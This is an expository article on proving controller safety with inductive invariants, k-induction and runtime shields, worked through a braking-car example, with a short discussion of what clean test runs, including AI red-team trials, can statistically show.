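# Inductive invariants as safety proofs for controllers with continuous states and actions

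## Transition systems, controllers and unsafe states

Safety verification is the branch of computer science and control engineering that tries to prove that a system never does what its designers have forbidden. The system may be a program, a network protocol, or a machine controlled by software, such as a car, a drone or a docking spacecraft. The controlling software reads the machine's condition at regular intervals and chooses what to do next. Sometimes this software is a neural network that learned its behaviour by trial and error. A safety proof for such a machine can take the form of an inductive invariant.

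A transition system describes anything that changes in steps. It has a set of states, a set of initial states, and a rule that gives the possible next states, called successors, for each state and action. An action is a choice available to whatever steers the system. A run starts in an initial state and moves from successor to successor, and a state is reachable if some run visits it.

The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, course notes on transition systems, gives a small example. A robot starts at the point (0, 5) on an infinite grid. At each step it moves either north (one up) or southeast (one right and one down). The point (3, 3) is reachable, because three moves southeast and one north lead there. The grid points in a circle of radius 3 around the origin form the unsafe set, which contains the states the system must never visit under the specification.

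A controller is a rule that picks the robot's action in each state, which so far has been a free choice. (In reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and error, a controller is usually called a policy.) When a controller chooses all the actions, the result is again a transition system, called the closed loop. If the controller always sends the robot north, the closed loop has a single run, (0, 5), (0, 6), (0, 7) and so on, and (3, 3) is no longer reachable. The same controller would drive a robot that starts at (0, −5) into the circle. Safety is therefore a property of the whole closed loop, including its initial states, and can't be determined from the controller alone.

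The definition allows a state and an action to have more than one successor. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, allow for a bounded disturbance in their systems' motion, so a state and an action determine only a range of possible successors. A safe system then has to be safe for every successor in that range.

### Why continuous states cannot be listed

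If a system has finitely many states, a computer can check whether it is safe by enumerating all the reachable states. It starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds successors until no new states appear. On the robot's infinite grid this procedure may run forever, though one can still number the grid points and visit them in turn.

A state is continuous when its components are real numbers, such as a distance, a speed or an angle. Zhu and colleagues define the states as all assignments of real numbers to a set of variables, and the actions as an infinite set of real vectors. Even an infinite list cannot contain every real number between 0 and 1, so a procedure that visits states one at a time always misses some.

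Checking every state individually is impractical even if we consider only the finitely many numbers a computer can store. Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸, and a program that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. The true position of a physical object also doesn't have to be one of the numbers a computer can store.

Simplifying the controller makes verification only partly easier. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and study controllers that assign one fixed action to each cell, so each controller is a finite table. There are still infinitely many states, however, and two states in the same cell can end up in different cells one step later, even though they receive the same action. A verifier therefore has to reason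 about whole sets of states at once.

### A car approaching an obstacle

A car drives towards a fixed obstacle. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v ≥ 0 is the speed in metres per second. Once a second (T = 1 s) the controller reads the state and picks an acceleration a, which can be any real number from −8 to +2 m/s². The car keeps that acceleration until the next decision (a zero-order hold). The car never reverses.

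The unsafe set consists of all states with d < 0. A state with d = 0, where the bumper just touches the obstacle, counts as safe. The set also excludes states where a collision is unavoidable but has not yet happened. For example, a car 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is outside the unsafe set, although even under full braking it will cover 16 m in the next second.

Suppose first that v + a ≥ 0, so that the car does not come to rest before the second is over. Its speed changes evenly from v to v + a, and it covers the average of the two, v + a/2 metres. With a prime for the values one second later, the update is

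d′ = d − (v + a/2), v′ = v + a.

From 50 m and 20 m/s, full braking leads to (34, 12) and full acceleration to (29, 22). The accelerations in between lead to all the points on the line segment joining these two. This one state thus has infinitely many successors, whereas the robot on the grid had two.

If v + a < 0, the brakes stop the car within the second and the formula no longer applies. The car comes to rest after v/|a| seconds, having covered v²/(2|a|) metres, and stands still for the remainder:

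d′ = d − v²/(2|a|), v′ = 0.

Suppose we overlook this case for a car braking fully from 4 m/s. The first formula then gives a distance of 4 − 4 = 0 m and a final speed of −4 m/s, as if the car rolled one metre forward and one metre back. The actual car stops after half a second, one metre closer to the obstacle. If the obstacle was half a metre away, the car has crashed, but the formula gives a safe state.

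Similar models are common in the verification literature. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) models a robot that chooses any acceleration between −b and A and holds it for a full control cycle, with the same special case for a robot that stops before the cycle ends. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) also models a car with v ≥ 0 and a control period T. Kresse and colleagues use a cruise-control task in which distance and speed are relative to a car ahead and the controller decides every 0.1 s. Relative speed can be positive or negative, so the first formula, with the sign of v reversed, covers every case there.

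The update for the car is exact because motion under constant acceleration has a simple solution. Many systems have no such solution, so their models contain an approximation. Zhu and colleagues use Euler's method, which estimates the change over a step by multiplying the rate of change at the start of the step by the step's length. For the car, this method would drop the term a/2. After one step, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² would be one metre closer to the obstacle than in the model, and a proof about the model would have the same error.

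### The safety question

A simple controller keeps the speed constant while d is above 40 and brakes at −8 m/s² once d is 40 or less. The initial states are all those with v = 20 and d from 100 to 200. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so a threshold of 40 m appears to leave a margin of 15 m. Here are two runs of the closed loop.

| Time (s) | Start at 100 m | Start at 102 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d = 100, v = 20 | d = 102, v = 20 |
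| 1 | d = 80, v = 20 | d = 82, v = 20 |
| 2 | d = 60, v = 20 | d = 62, v = 20 |
| 3 | d = 40, v = 20 | d = 42, v = 20 |
| 4 | d = 24, v = 12 | d = 22, v = 20 |
| 5 | d = 16, v = 4 | d = 6, v = 12 |
| 6 | d = 15, v = 0 | d = −2, v = 4 |

The car that starts two metres further away crashes. At the third second its distance is still just above the threshold, so it keeps its speed for another second. By then it has 22 m left but needs 25 m to stop.

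The closed loop is safe if no run, from any initial state and of any length, reaches an unsafe state. A single run that reaches an unsafe state is enough to prove the system unsafe, as the right-hand column does for this controller. Proving safety means ruling out infinitely many paths, according to the University of Washington notes. For the car, the starting distances form a continuum, and each run goes on without end.

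Some safety guarantees cover only a limited time. Kresse and colleagues distinguish a controller that is certified safe for its first H steps from one that is certified safe forever. Zhu and colleagues consider an infinite horizon because reinforcement learning works with runs of finite length. A controller may have earned high rewards in every training run without anyone having examined what it does beyond the length of those runs.

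### What clean test runs show

Testing a controller, the obvious alternative to a proof, can miss crashes. Suppose a tester runs the threshold controller from 100 m, 110 m, 120 m and so on up to 200 m. The car doesn't crash in any of these eleven runs, yet it crashes from every start strictly between 100 and 105 m, between 120 and 125 m, and so on, which is a quarter of all starting distances. The tests miss these intervals because their 10 m spacing happens to divide evenly into the 20 m that the car covers each second.

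Testing this controller from twenty random starting distances would have had a 99.7% chance of producing at least one crash, but random testing can easily miss rare failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate when no run fails. For 1,000 runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3% per run. If the true rate were higher, all 1,000 runs would succeed less than 5% of the time.

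Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the shortcut 3/n to surgeons and credit it to the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest rate of such injuries compatible with these records ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

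The 0.3% rate applies to each run, so if the true rate sits at that limit, the chance of at least one crash in the next 1,000 runs is 95%. Showing that an event is very rare can take a prohibitive number of tests. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence that autonomous vehicles are safe with respect to deaths and injuries. The target in the report, as quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, is a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatality, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour.

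Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic for safety tests of AI models, where 299 clean trials are enough to exclude a failure rate of 1% at the 95% level. These figures hold only if the trials are approximately independent and the test inputs represent those that occur in use, and a tester has to defend both assumptions. The second assumption fails, for example, if a thousand clean runs on dry roads are used to bound the failure rate on ice.

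Going from single attempts to long operation takes further assumptions about how one attempt affects the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent attempting a dangerous task with four stages, after the agent has failed all ten trials at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 further attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps the stages it has already passed, the bound drops to 10 attempts.

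Every test run also has to end, so it can miss a later collision. A car moving at 1 cm per second towards an obstacle 15 m away hits it after 1,500 seconds, but a 1,000-second test records a safe run. Repeating the test would not help, because each repetition stops at 1,000 seconds.

Testing is still useful because it finds common failures with little effort. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, Zhu and colleagues saw an inverted pendulum controlled by a neural network enter the unsafe set 41 times. Results are harder to interpret when no run fails. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller to steer a simulated car past two obstacles and sampled 1,000 runs, all of them safe. Their verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, and this set overlapped the unsafe set at the third step. The 1,000 safe runs are not enough to determine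 whether the overlap comes from rare behaviour that the sampling missed or from states in the computed set that no run can reach.

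## What makes a set of states an inductive invariant

A safety proof has to cover every run of the closed loop, but it does not have to follow any of them. It is enough to find a set of states in which every run starts, which no step leaves, and which contains nothing unsafe. Let S₀ be the set of initial states and U the unsafe set, and let s → s′ mean that s′ is a successor of s in the closed loop. A set of states I is an inductive invariant if

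- S₀ ⊆ I (it contains every initial state),
- I ∩ U = ∅ (it contains no unsafe state), and
- whenever s ∈ I and s → s′, then s′ ∈ I (it is closed under steps).

For the robot that starts at (0, 5) and moves north or southeast, the points with x + y ≥ 5 form an inductive invariant. The starting point has x + y = 5. A move southeast leaves the sum unchanged and a move north raises it by one, so no move leads out of the set. No point in the set lies in the circle of radius 3 either. Points in the circle have x² + y² ≤ 9, but points in the set have x² + y² ≥ (x + y)²/2 ≥ 12.5.

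Induction on the length of a run proves that these conditions imply safety. After zero steps, a run is in an initial state, which lies in I. Suppose every state a run can visit after n steps lies in I. Any state visited after n + 1 steps is a successor of one of these states, and I is closed under steps, so it also lies in I. Every reachable state is therefore in I, and since I contains no unsafe state, no run visits one.

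This argument doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. For the robot, we considered one arbitrary point and its two moves, and the same kind of reasoning works when a state has a continuum of successors.

Usage varies slightly. The University of Washington notes and *Invariants*, a documentation page for the program verifier Verus, require only that an inductive invariant contain the initial states and be closed under steps. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019) calls a set that also excludes the unsafe states a "safe inductive invariant".

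### From Turing to Floyd and Hoare

The method began as a way of checking programs. In a 1949 talk in Cambridge, which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*, Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition, which is easier if the total of each column is written down, because the checker can then take the columns one at a time. Turing proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that a checker could verify each assertion separately. His example was a program that computes factorials by repeated addition.

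Turing's talk did not yet contain the whole method. Apt and Olderog (2019) point out in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that he stated no invariants for the program's two loops. In the discussion, the physicist Douglas Hartree objected that Turing's use of "induction" was misleading, since mathematicians would take it to mean mathematical induction.

*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) made the connection to mathematical induction explicit. Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that, for each command, if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is also true. The correctness of the whole program then follows "by induction on the number of commands executed". Floyd credited the idea to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Peter Naur had published a similar but less formal approach in 1966.

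Tony Hoare's 1969 rule for loops is close to the modern definition. If a property is true before a loop starts and every pass preserves it, it is still true when the loop ends. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The equation x = r + y·q is true at the start, and every pass preserves it. The loop stops when r falls below y, and the equation then guarantees that q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

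Ranzato (2020) writes in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* that the general form of the principle, which applies to any transition system and any set of states, probably first appeared in a 1982 paper by Patrick and Radhia Cousot.

### The car under full braking

Suppose that the car from the previous section starts at 20 m/s, between 100 and 200 m from the obstacle, and that its controller always brakes at −8 m/s². It stops after 25 m, so it is safe. The set of all states with d ≥ 0 contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones, but it is not an inductive invariant because it is not closed under steps. For example, (1, 20) leads to the unsafe state (−15, 12).

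The braking car never reaches the state (1, 20), and d ≥ 0 is true in every state it does reach. A property that is true in all reachable states is an invariant. An inductive invariant must also be closed under steps from every state in the set, including states that no run visits.

The set of states with v² ≤ 16d meets that demand. A car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop at −8 m/s², so the inequality describes the cars that still have room to stop. To prove that the set is closed, we can follow the quantity v² − 16d through one step. If v ≥ 8, the car is still moving or has just come to rest when the second is over, with d′ = d − (v − 4) and v′ = v − 8. Then

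v′² − 16d′ = (v² − 16v + 64) − (16d − 16v + 64) = v² − 16d.

If v < 8, the car stops within the second, with d′ = d − v²/16 and v′ = 0. Then

v′² − 16d′ = 0 − (16d − v²) = v² − 16d.

The quantity does not change in either case or once the car is at rest, so if it was at most zero before the step, it is at most zero afterwards. The initial states satisfy the inequality, since 20² = 400 and 16d is at least 1,600. No unsafe state satisfies it, since d < 0 would require v² to be negative. The set is therefore an inductive invariant, and the car is safe forever from any state in it.

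This proof is about the car together with its controller. The threshold controller from the previous section keeps the speed constant above 40 m, and for that closed loop the same set is not inductive. It contains (42, 20), because 400 ≤ 672, but the next state is (22, 20), and 400 is greater than 352. (A controlled invariant, by contrast, only requires each state to have some action that keeps the system in the set.)

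### Counterexamples to induction and strengthening

The step from (1, 20) to (−15, 12) is a counterexample to induction for the set d ≥ 0 because it starts in the set and ends outside it. Unlike the crash from 102 m in the previous section, it does not show that a real run can go wrong. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) note in *CIll* that if a property is true in all reachable states, its counterexamples to induction can only start in unreachable ones. If one started in a reachable state, a run could get to that state, take the step, and reach a state where the property is false. A verifier that finds a counterexample to induction still has to determine whether the system is unsafe or the set is merely too large.

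If the set is too large, strengthening replaces it with a smaller set that excludes the counterexample state and still contains the initial states. If the new set has counterexamples of its own, the process repeats.

Whether the process finishes can depend on how much each round removes. Suppose a verifier starts from d ≥ 0 and removes the states from which the braking car crashes within one second, then those from which it crashes within two, and so on. After n rounds it has removed every doomed state with a speed of up to 8n m/s, because those cars stop within n seconds, but some doomed states at higher speeds remain. If the model has no top speed, the process never finishes, whereas imposing the single inequality v² ≤ 16d removes all the doomed states at once.

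Direct attempts to prove a desired property by induction usually fail, as Somenzi and Bradley observe in *IC3*, a paper on a hardware verification algorithm. For the car, the desired property concerns only distance, but whether it stays true also depends on speed. Somenzi and Bradley quote two remedies from a textbook by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli: proving a stronger property, or proving other invariants first and using them as assumptions.

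Bradley's *Understanding IC3* illustrates both with two numbers, x and y, that start at 1. Each step increases x by 1 and y by the old value of x. Induction on y ≥ 1 alone can't prove that y ≥ 1 always holds, because a step from x = −1 and y = 1 leads to y = 0. But every step preserves x ≥ 0, whatever y is, and y can't decrease while x ≥ 0.

If each step instead adds the old y to x and the old x to y, neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is closed by itself any more, since a very negative value of one number would make the other fall below its bound. The set where both inequalities hold is closed, so the two can be proved together, but no longer one after the other.

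### Assuming more than one step

A different remedy keeps the property and assumes more about the past. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described this approach, now known as k-induction, for digital circuits. A property is k-inductive if two things are true:

- the first k states of every run have the property, and
- whenever k consecutive states have it, every possible next state has it too.

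The k consecutive states can start anywhere, including in unreachable states. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction.

For the braking car, the property "d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 20" is 4-inductive but not 3-inductive. A car that starts 24.5 m away at 20 m/s is 8.5 m away after one second and 0.5 m away after two, so three consecutive states have the property, but after three seconds it has overshot by half a metre. Four consecutive states are enough because a car with a speed of at most 20 m/s stops within three seconds. If all four have the property, the car is standing still in the fourth and will stay there. The first four states of every run also have the property, since a car that starts at 100 m is at 84, 76 and 75 m after one, two and three seconds.

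Without the speed limit, k-induction fails for every k. The state (1, 20) can follow (25, 28), which can follow (57, 36), and so on backwards without end. All these states satisfy d ≥ 0, so a sequence of them can be as long as we like and still lead to a crash. According to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), safety properties of software are often not k-inductive for any k. Verification tools therefore add auxiliary invariants, such as v ≤ 20 in this example.

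Sheeran and colleagues also required all the states in a sequence to be different. For a finite system, this guarantees that some k works if the property is true in all reachable states, because no sequence can be longer than the number of states. The guarantee does not extend to the car, because the speeds in its backward sequence are already all different. Even for finite systems, k can be very large. The TU Graz lecture slides *Model Checking with Inductive Invariants* give a system with a chain of n states for which k has to be n + 1.

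*Interpolating Strong Induction* states that a system has a safe k-inductive invariant exactly when it has a safe inductive one. The states that have the k-inductive property and keep it for the next k − 1 steps form such an inductive invariant. For the car with k = 4, these are the states with v ≤ 20 and v² ≤ 16d, so the construction produces the stopping-distance formula from a property that did not include it.

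k-induction can work with a simpler formula than ordinary induction, but the check is harder. According to *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023), the corresponding ordinary invariant is often significantly more complex, while *Interpolating Strong Induction* describes the two as usually similar in size. For the car, the ordinary invariant is hardly longer.

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to continuous states. It assigns each state a number E that is at most 0 at the start of every run. E may rise by at most ε in a single step, but k steps after any state with E ≤ 0, it must be no higher than it was at that state. E therefore never exceeds (k − 1)ε during a run, and the system is safe if every unsafe state has a higher value.

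### The smallest and the largest inductive invariant

A safe system usually has many inductive invariants, and by the induction on run length, each of them contains all the reachable states. The set of reachable states is itself an inductive invariant because it contains the initial states, every successor of a reachable state is reachable, and no reachable state of a safe system is unsafe. It is therefore the smallest inductive invariant.

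The largest inductive invariant consists of all states that are not unsafe and can never lead to an unsafe state. This set is closed under steps, because if a state's successor could lead to an unsafe state, so could the state itself. It contains the initial states if the system is safe. It also contains every other inductive invariant, because a run that starts in an inductive invariant stays there and so never reaches an unsafe state.

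For the braking car we can write down both. The reachable states form four line segments, one for each speed the car has when the controller reads the state:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance to the obstacle (m) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100 to 200 |
| 12 | 84 to 184 |
| 4 | 76 to 176 |
| 0 | 75 to 175 |

The largest inductive invariant is v² ≤ 16d, because any car outside this set needs more room to stop than it has. It is also the easier one to describe in this example. Other invariants lie in between, such as the set of states from which the car stops with at least 50 m left.

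A set can contain every reachable state and exclude every state that leads to a crash without being inductive. The states with v² ≤ 16d and d ≥ 75 form such a set. It contains (75, 20), which leads to (59, 12), a state outside the set.

An inductive invariant separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. States that are neither reachable nor unsafe can be on either side, as five points on the robot's grid show for the invariant x + y ≥ 5. A common way of describing inductive invariants instead equates unreachable with unsafe. For example, Zhu and colleagues write in the summary of their contributions that their invariant "separates all reachable (safe) and unreachable (unsafe) states", although their formal conditions are correct.

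| Point | In the invariant | Reachable | Unsafe | Can lead to an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | yes | yes | no | no |
| (−1, 6) | yes | no | no | no |
| (3, 1) | no | no | no | no |
| (0, −4) | no | no | no | yes |
| (0, −3) | no | no | yes | yes |

The robot never gets to (−1, 6), because it starts at x = 0 and cannot move west. The point (3, 1) comes from the University of Washington's *Section 2 worksheet*, which finds all the points from which the robot can never enter the circle. These are the points with x + y ≥ 5, the points with x ≥ 4, and (3, 1). From (3, 1) the robot can only move to (3, 2) or (4, 0), and it cannot enter the circle from either.

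Zhu and colleagues also presume that their inverted pendulum can reach an unsafe state from the states that look safe but lie outside the invariant. That would follow if they had found the largest inductive invariant, but the three conditions do not require an invariant to be the largest. Their solver looks for an invariant of a particular mathematical form, and such a set may leave out harmless states, just as x + y ≥ 5 leaves out (3, 1). The proof does not cover a system outside the invariant, which may or may not go on to reach an unsafe state.

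### Why an invariant that exists can be hard to write down

A system with an inductive invariant is safe. Conversely, every safe system has an inductive invariant, because its reachable set is one. A search for inductive invariants therefore does not exclude any safe system in principle.

The definition of the reachable set gives little help in finding an inductive invariant, because it refers to the infinitely many runs that the proof was supposed to avoid. To check that a set is closed under steps and contains no unsafe state, a verifier needs a description it can calculate with, such as an inequality between d and v. Ranzato notes that for most interesting classes of systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an inductive invariant exists.

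Even a simple safe system can have a complicated reachable set. If the car with the threshold controller starts at 20 m/s between 1,005 and 1,020 m from the obstacle, every run is safe, because the car always begins to brake between 25 and 40 m away. The reachable states at 20 m/s form 50 separate segments: 1,005–1,020 m, 985–1,000 m, and so on down to 25–40 m. A car at this speed in a gap between segments, for example between 40 and 45 m, would crash.

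Every inductive invariant for this closed loop must contain all 50 segments and none of the 49 gaps. Suppose one such invariant is the set where some polynomial in d and v is at most zero. At v = 20, the polynomial must be positive inside each gap and at most zero at the gap's two ends, so it is zero at both ends. It therefore has at least 98 zeros, and its degree is at least 98.

A formula that can refer to remainders is much shorter. One inductive invariant consists of the states with d ≤ 40 and v² ≤ 16d, plus the states with v = 20 and d > 40 where d divided by 20 leaves a remainder of 0 or at least 5. How hard an invariant is to write down therefore depends on the kind of formula allowed, and for some safe systems no formula of a given kind describes an inductive invariant that proves safety.

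Su and colleagues give a similar example from hardware. A small circuit adds the same three inputs in two different orders and stores the intermediate results in registers r1 to r4. The property to prove is that the two totals always agree, and the equation r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 is enough to prove it. Many hardware verifiers, however, build their invariants by combining simple conditions on individual bits. Without auxiliary variables, the number of such conditions required to express the equation grows exponentially with the number of bits in each register.

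## How an invariant guarantees that every executed action is safe

An inductive invariant is a set of states that also separates safe actions from unsafe ones. For a state s in an invariant I, the safe action set A(s) consists of the actions whose successors all lie in I. If I is an inductive invariant of the closed loop with a controller g, then g's action in each state s of I belongs to A(s), since otherwise some step would leave I. Every run stays in I, so a verified controller acting alone executes only safe actions.

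For the car, v² ≤ 16d is an inductive invariant of the closed loop with the controller that always brakes at −8 m/s². The same invariant tells us which other accelerations are safe. If the car does not come to rest within the second, an acceleration a takes it to the distance d − v − a/2 and the speed v + a, so a is safe if

(v + a)² ≤ 16(d − v − a/2), or equivalently a ≤ √(16 + 16d − 8v) − v − 4.

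At 50 m and 20 m/s, the acceleration limit is about 1.61 m/s². Keeping the speed constant (a = 0) leads to (30, 20), where the car needs 25 m to stop and has 30 m, so this action is safe. Accelerating at +2 m/s² leads to (29, 22). Stopping from 22 m/s takes 22²/16 = 30.25 m, more than the remaining 29 m, so this action is unsafe.

The state (29, 22) is not in the unsafe set, but a car that brakes fully from there passes through (11, 14) and (1, 6) and hits the obstacle in the fourth second after the decision to accelerate. A check for unsafe states only one step ahead would have allowed the acceleration.

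*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres per second. Opening it above 93 litres is therefore unsafe, since 6 more litres could raise the level from 94 to 100.

### An unverified controller behind a shield

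A car that always brakes is safe but never gets anywhere. Driving well takes a more capable controller f, perhaps a neural network that nobody has verified. A shield is a runtime component that sits between f and the car. It contains the invariant I and the verified controller g, which now serves as the fallback controller. In each state f proposes an action, and the shield executes

- f(s), if all its successors lie in I, and
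- g(s) otherwise.

If I is an inductive invariant of the closed loop with g, then every run of the shielded system stays in I, whatever f proposes. From any state s in I, the shield executes either f(s) or g(s). All successors lie in I in the first case because f(s) has passed the test, and in the second because I is closed under g's steps. The set is therefore closed under the steps of the shielded system. Since it still contains the initial states and no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant of that system too.

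The proof uses nothing about f. The controller could be a network in the middle of its training, a random number generator, or an opponent who knows the invariant and is trying to cause a crash. Suppose it always proposes +2 m/s², starting from 50 m and 20 m/s:

| Time (s) | State (d, v) | +2 would lead to | Distance needed to stop from there (m) | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (50, 20) | (29, 22) | 30.25 | −8 |
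| 1 | (34, 12) | (21, 14) | 12.25 | +2 |
| 2 | (21, 14) | (6, 16) | 16 | −8 |
| 3 | (11, 6) | (4, 8) | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | (4, 8) | (−5, 10) | 6.25 | −8 |
| 5 | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0.25 | −8 |

The car stops with its bumper touching the obstacle and stays there. This is safe under the specification, though the ride would be unpleasant for a passenger.

Because only the fallback controller needs a proof, it can be much simpler than f. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) pairs a neural network with a linear fallback controller.

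### What the proof assumes

The guarantee rests on five premises:

- The run starts in I.
- The fallback controller keeps the system in I from every state in I.
- The successor test never accepts an action that has a successor outside I.
- The model allows for everything the real system can do.
- The shield delivers an action in time.

A car that starts 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is outside the invariant and crashes whatever the shield does. Outside the invariant, the shield can even cause a crash that f would have avoided. Suppose the fallback controller brakes at only −4 m/s². Stopping then takes v²/8 metres, so the matching invariant is v² ≤ 8d. From 30 m and 20 m/s, which is outside this set, f outputs full braking, which would stop the car after 25 m. But this action leads to (14, 12), also outside the set, so the shield overrides it and brakes at −4 m/s² instead. The same happens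 one second later, and the car hits the obstacle less than two seconds after the start. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, therefore calls for a separate strategy, such as braking or landing, for states outside the region that the shield protects.

The fallback controller and the invariant also have to match. If we combine the gentle fallback with the larger set v² ≤ 16d, the shield lets the car reach (25, 20), where only full braking can still stop it in time. The gentle fallback then takes the car to (7, 16), where even full braking needs 16 m and only 7 m remain.

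The successor test may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For the car, a test breaks this rule if it omits the case where the car stops within the second. With 0.25 m left and a speed of 2 m/s, such a test accepts braking at −4 m/s², although the car would stop 0.25 m too far.

This kind of test has to predict the successors before the system acts, and *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) criticises earlier shields for assuming that they can do so. When exact prediction is too hard, one can estimate the successors from samples. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues divide the state space into regions and simulate each action from a few chosen states per region. The shield's calculations omit any successor that none of these simulations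 produces. The paper therefore reports strong statistical evidence of safety but describes hard guarantees as out of reach.

The theorem is about the model, so it no longer applies if, for instance, a wet road limits the real car's braking to −5 m/s².

Finally, the car keeps moving while the shield calculates. At (25, 20), the car travels 10 m during a half-second delay at constant speed, and it cannot stop in the remaining 15 m. If the test misses its deadline, the shield can execute the fallback action, which needs no test. The fallback action must still be ready in time, which is easy for a car that simply brakes. Computing the whole safe action set can take much longer than testing one action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that computing this set may be intractable even when the set of safe states is convex. According to Krasowski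 and colleagues, a fallback controller is in that case the only feasible source of replacement actions.

### Removing actions or replacing them

The shield in the theorem is a post-posed shield, or post-shield, which replaces the controller's proposed action if necessary. A shield can also act before the controller chooses, by limiting the choice to the safe action set A(s). Alshiekh and colleagues call this a preemptive shield, and later papers often call it a pre-shield. The proof works for both, since both execute only actions from A(s). Inside the invariant, A(s) always contains the fallback action, so a pre-shield always leaves the controller at least one action.

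With finitely many actions, a pre-shield can test each one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that does this at every training step and gives the learner a true or false value for each action. Continuous actions cannot be listed, so a pre-shield needs a description of the whole safe action set. For the car, this set is the interval from −8 up to the limit computed above.

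Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple pre-shield for continuous actions, which maps the full range of actions linearly onto a smaller range of safe ones. Both ranges must be boxes with the same centre. The car's full range of −8 to +2 has its centre at −3, so at (50, 20) the largest suitable safe range is −7.61 to 1.61. The pre-shield changes a proposal of +2 to 1.61, but it also changes a proposal of 0, which was already safe, to −0.23. The method fails at (25, 20) because only −8 is safe there, so no safe range can be centred on −3.

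Post-shields are easier to add to an existing system. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that they work even with a finished controller that no longer learns. Instead of the fallback action, some shields substitute a random safe action, and others, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), substitute the safe action nearest to the proposal. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux object in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that random choices and fixed fallback controllers do not account for how the replacement affects later performance. Their shield, which is for systems with finitely many states, simulates safe continuations and uses the results to choose the replacement.

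When an action is replaced during training, the learner also receives a reward for an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the refused proposal or crediting it with the reward the replacement earned. The shield is still needed after training with either method, because a learner that gets credit for refused proposals has no reason to stop making them, and punishment does not guarantee that the final controller never chooses an unsafe action.

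Two experiments comparing pre-shields with post-shields favored different kinds, but their setups differed, so the results are compatible and neither shows that one kind is better in general. Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shields gave better controllers, but they switched their post-shield on only after training, so their learner had never experienced its interventions. Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on a simulated quadrotor, with ten training runs for each algorithm, and found that replacing unsafe actions earned more reward on average than restricting the choice beforehand. Their learners trained with the replacements from the start, and their pre-shield used the shrinking method, which may exclude many safe actions.

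### How many safe actions a shield allows

A shield that refused every proposal would satisfy the theorem, but it would lack permissiveness, which measures how many of the actually safe actions a shield allows. An action is actually safe if, whatever happens next, some controller could still keep the system out of the unsafe set forever.

For the car, the shield with v² ≤ 16d allows all such actions, because nothing stops the car faster than full braking. The shield with the gentle fallback and v² ≤ 8d allows far fewer. At 50 m and 20 m/s, it accepts only accelerations from −8 to −4 m/s², which is 42% of the safe range of −8 to 1.61 m/s². Both shields rule out a crash, but only the second forces a driver who wants to keep a constant speed to brake here.

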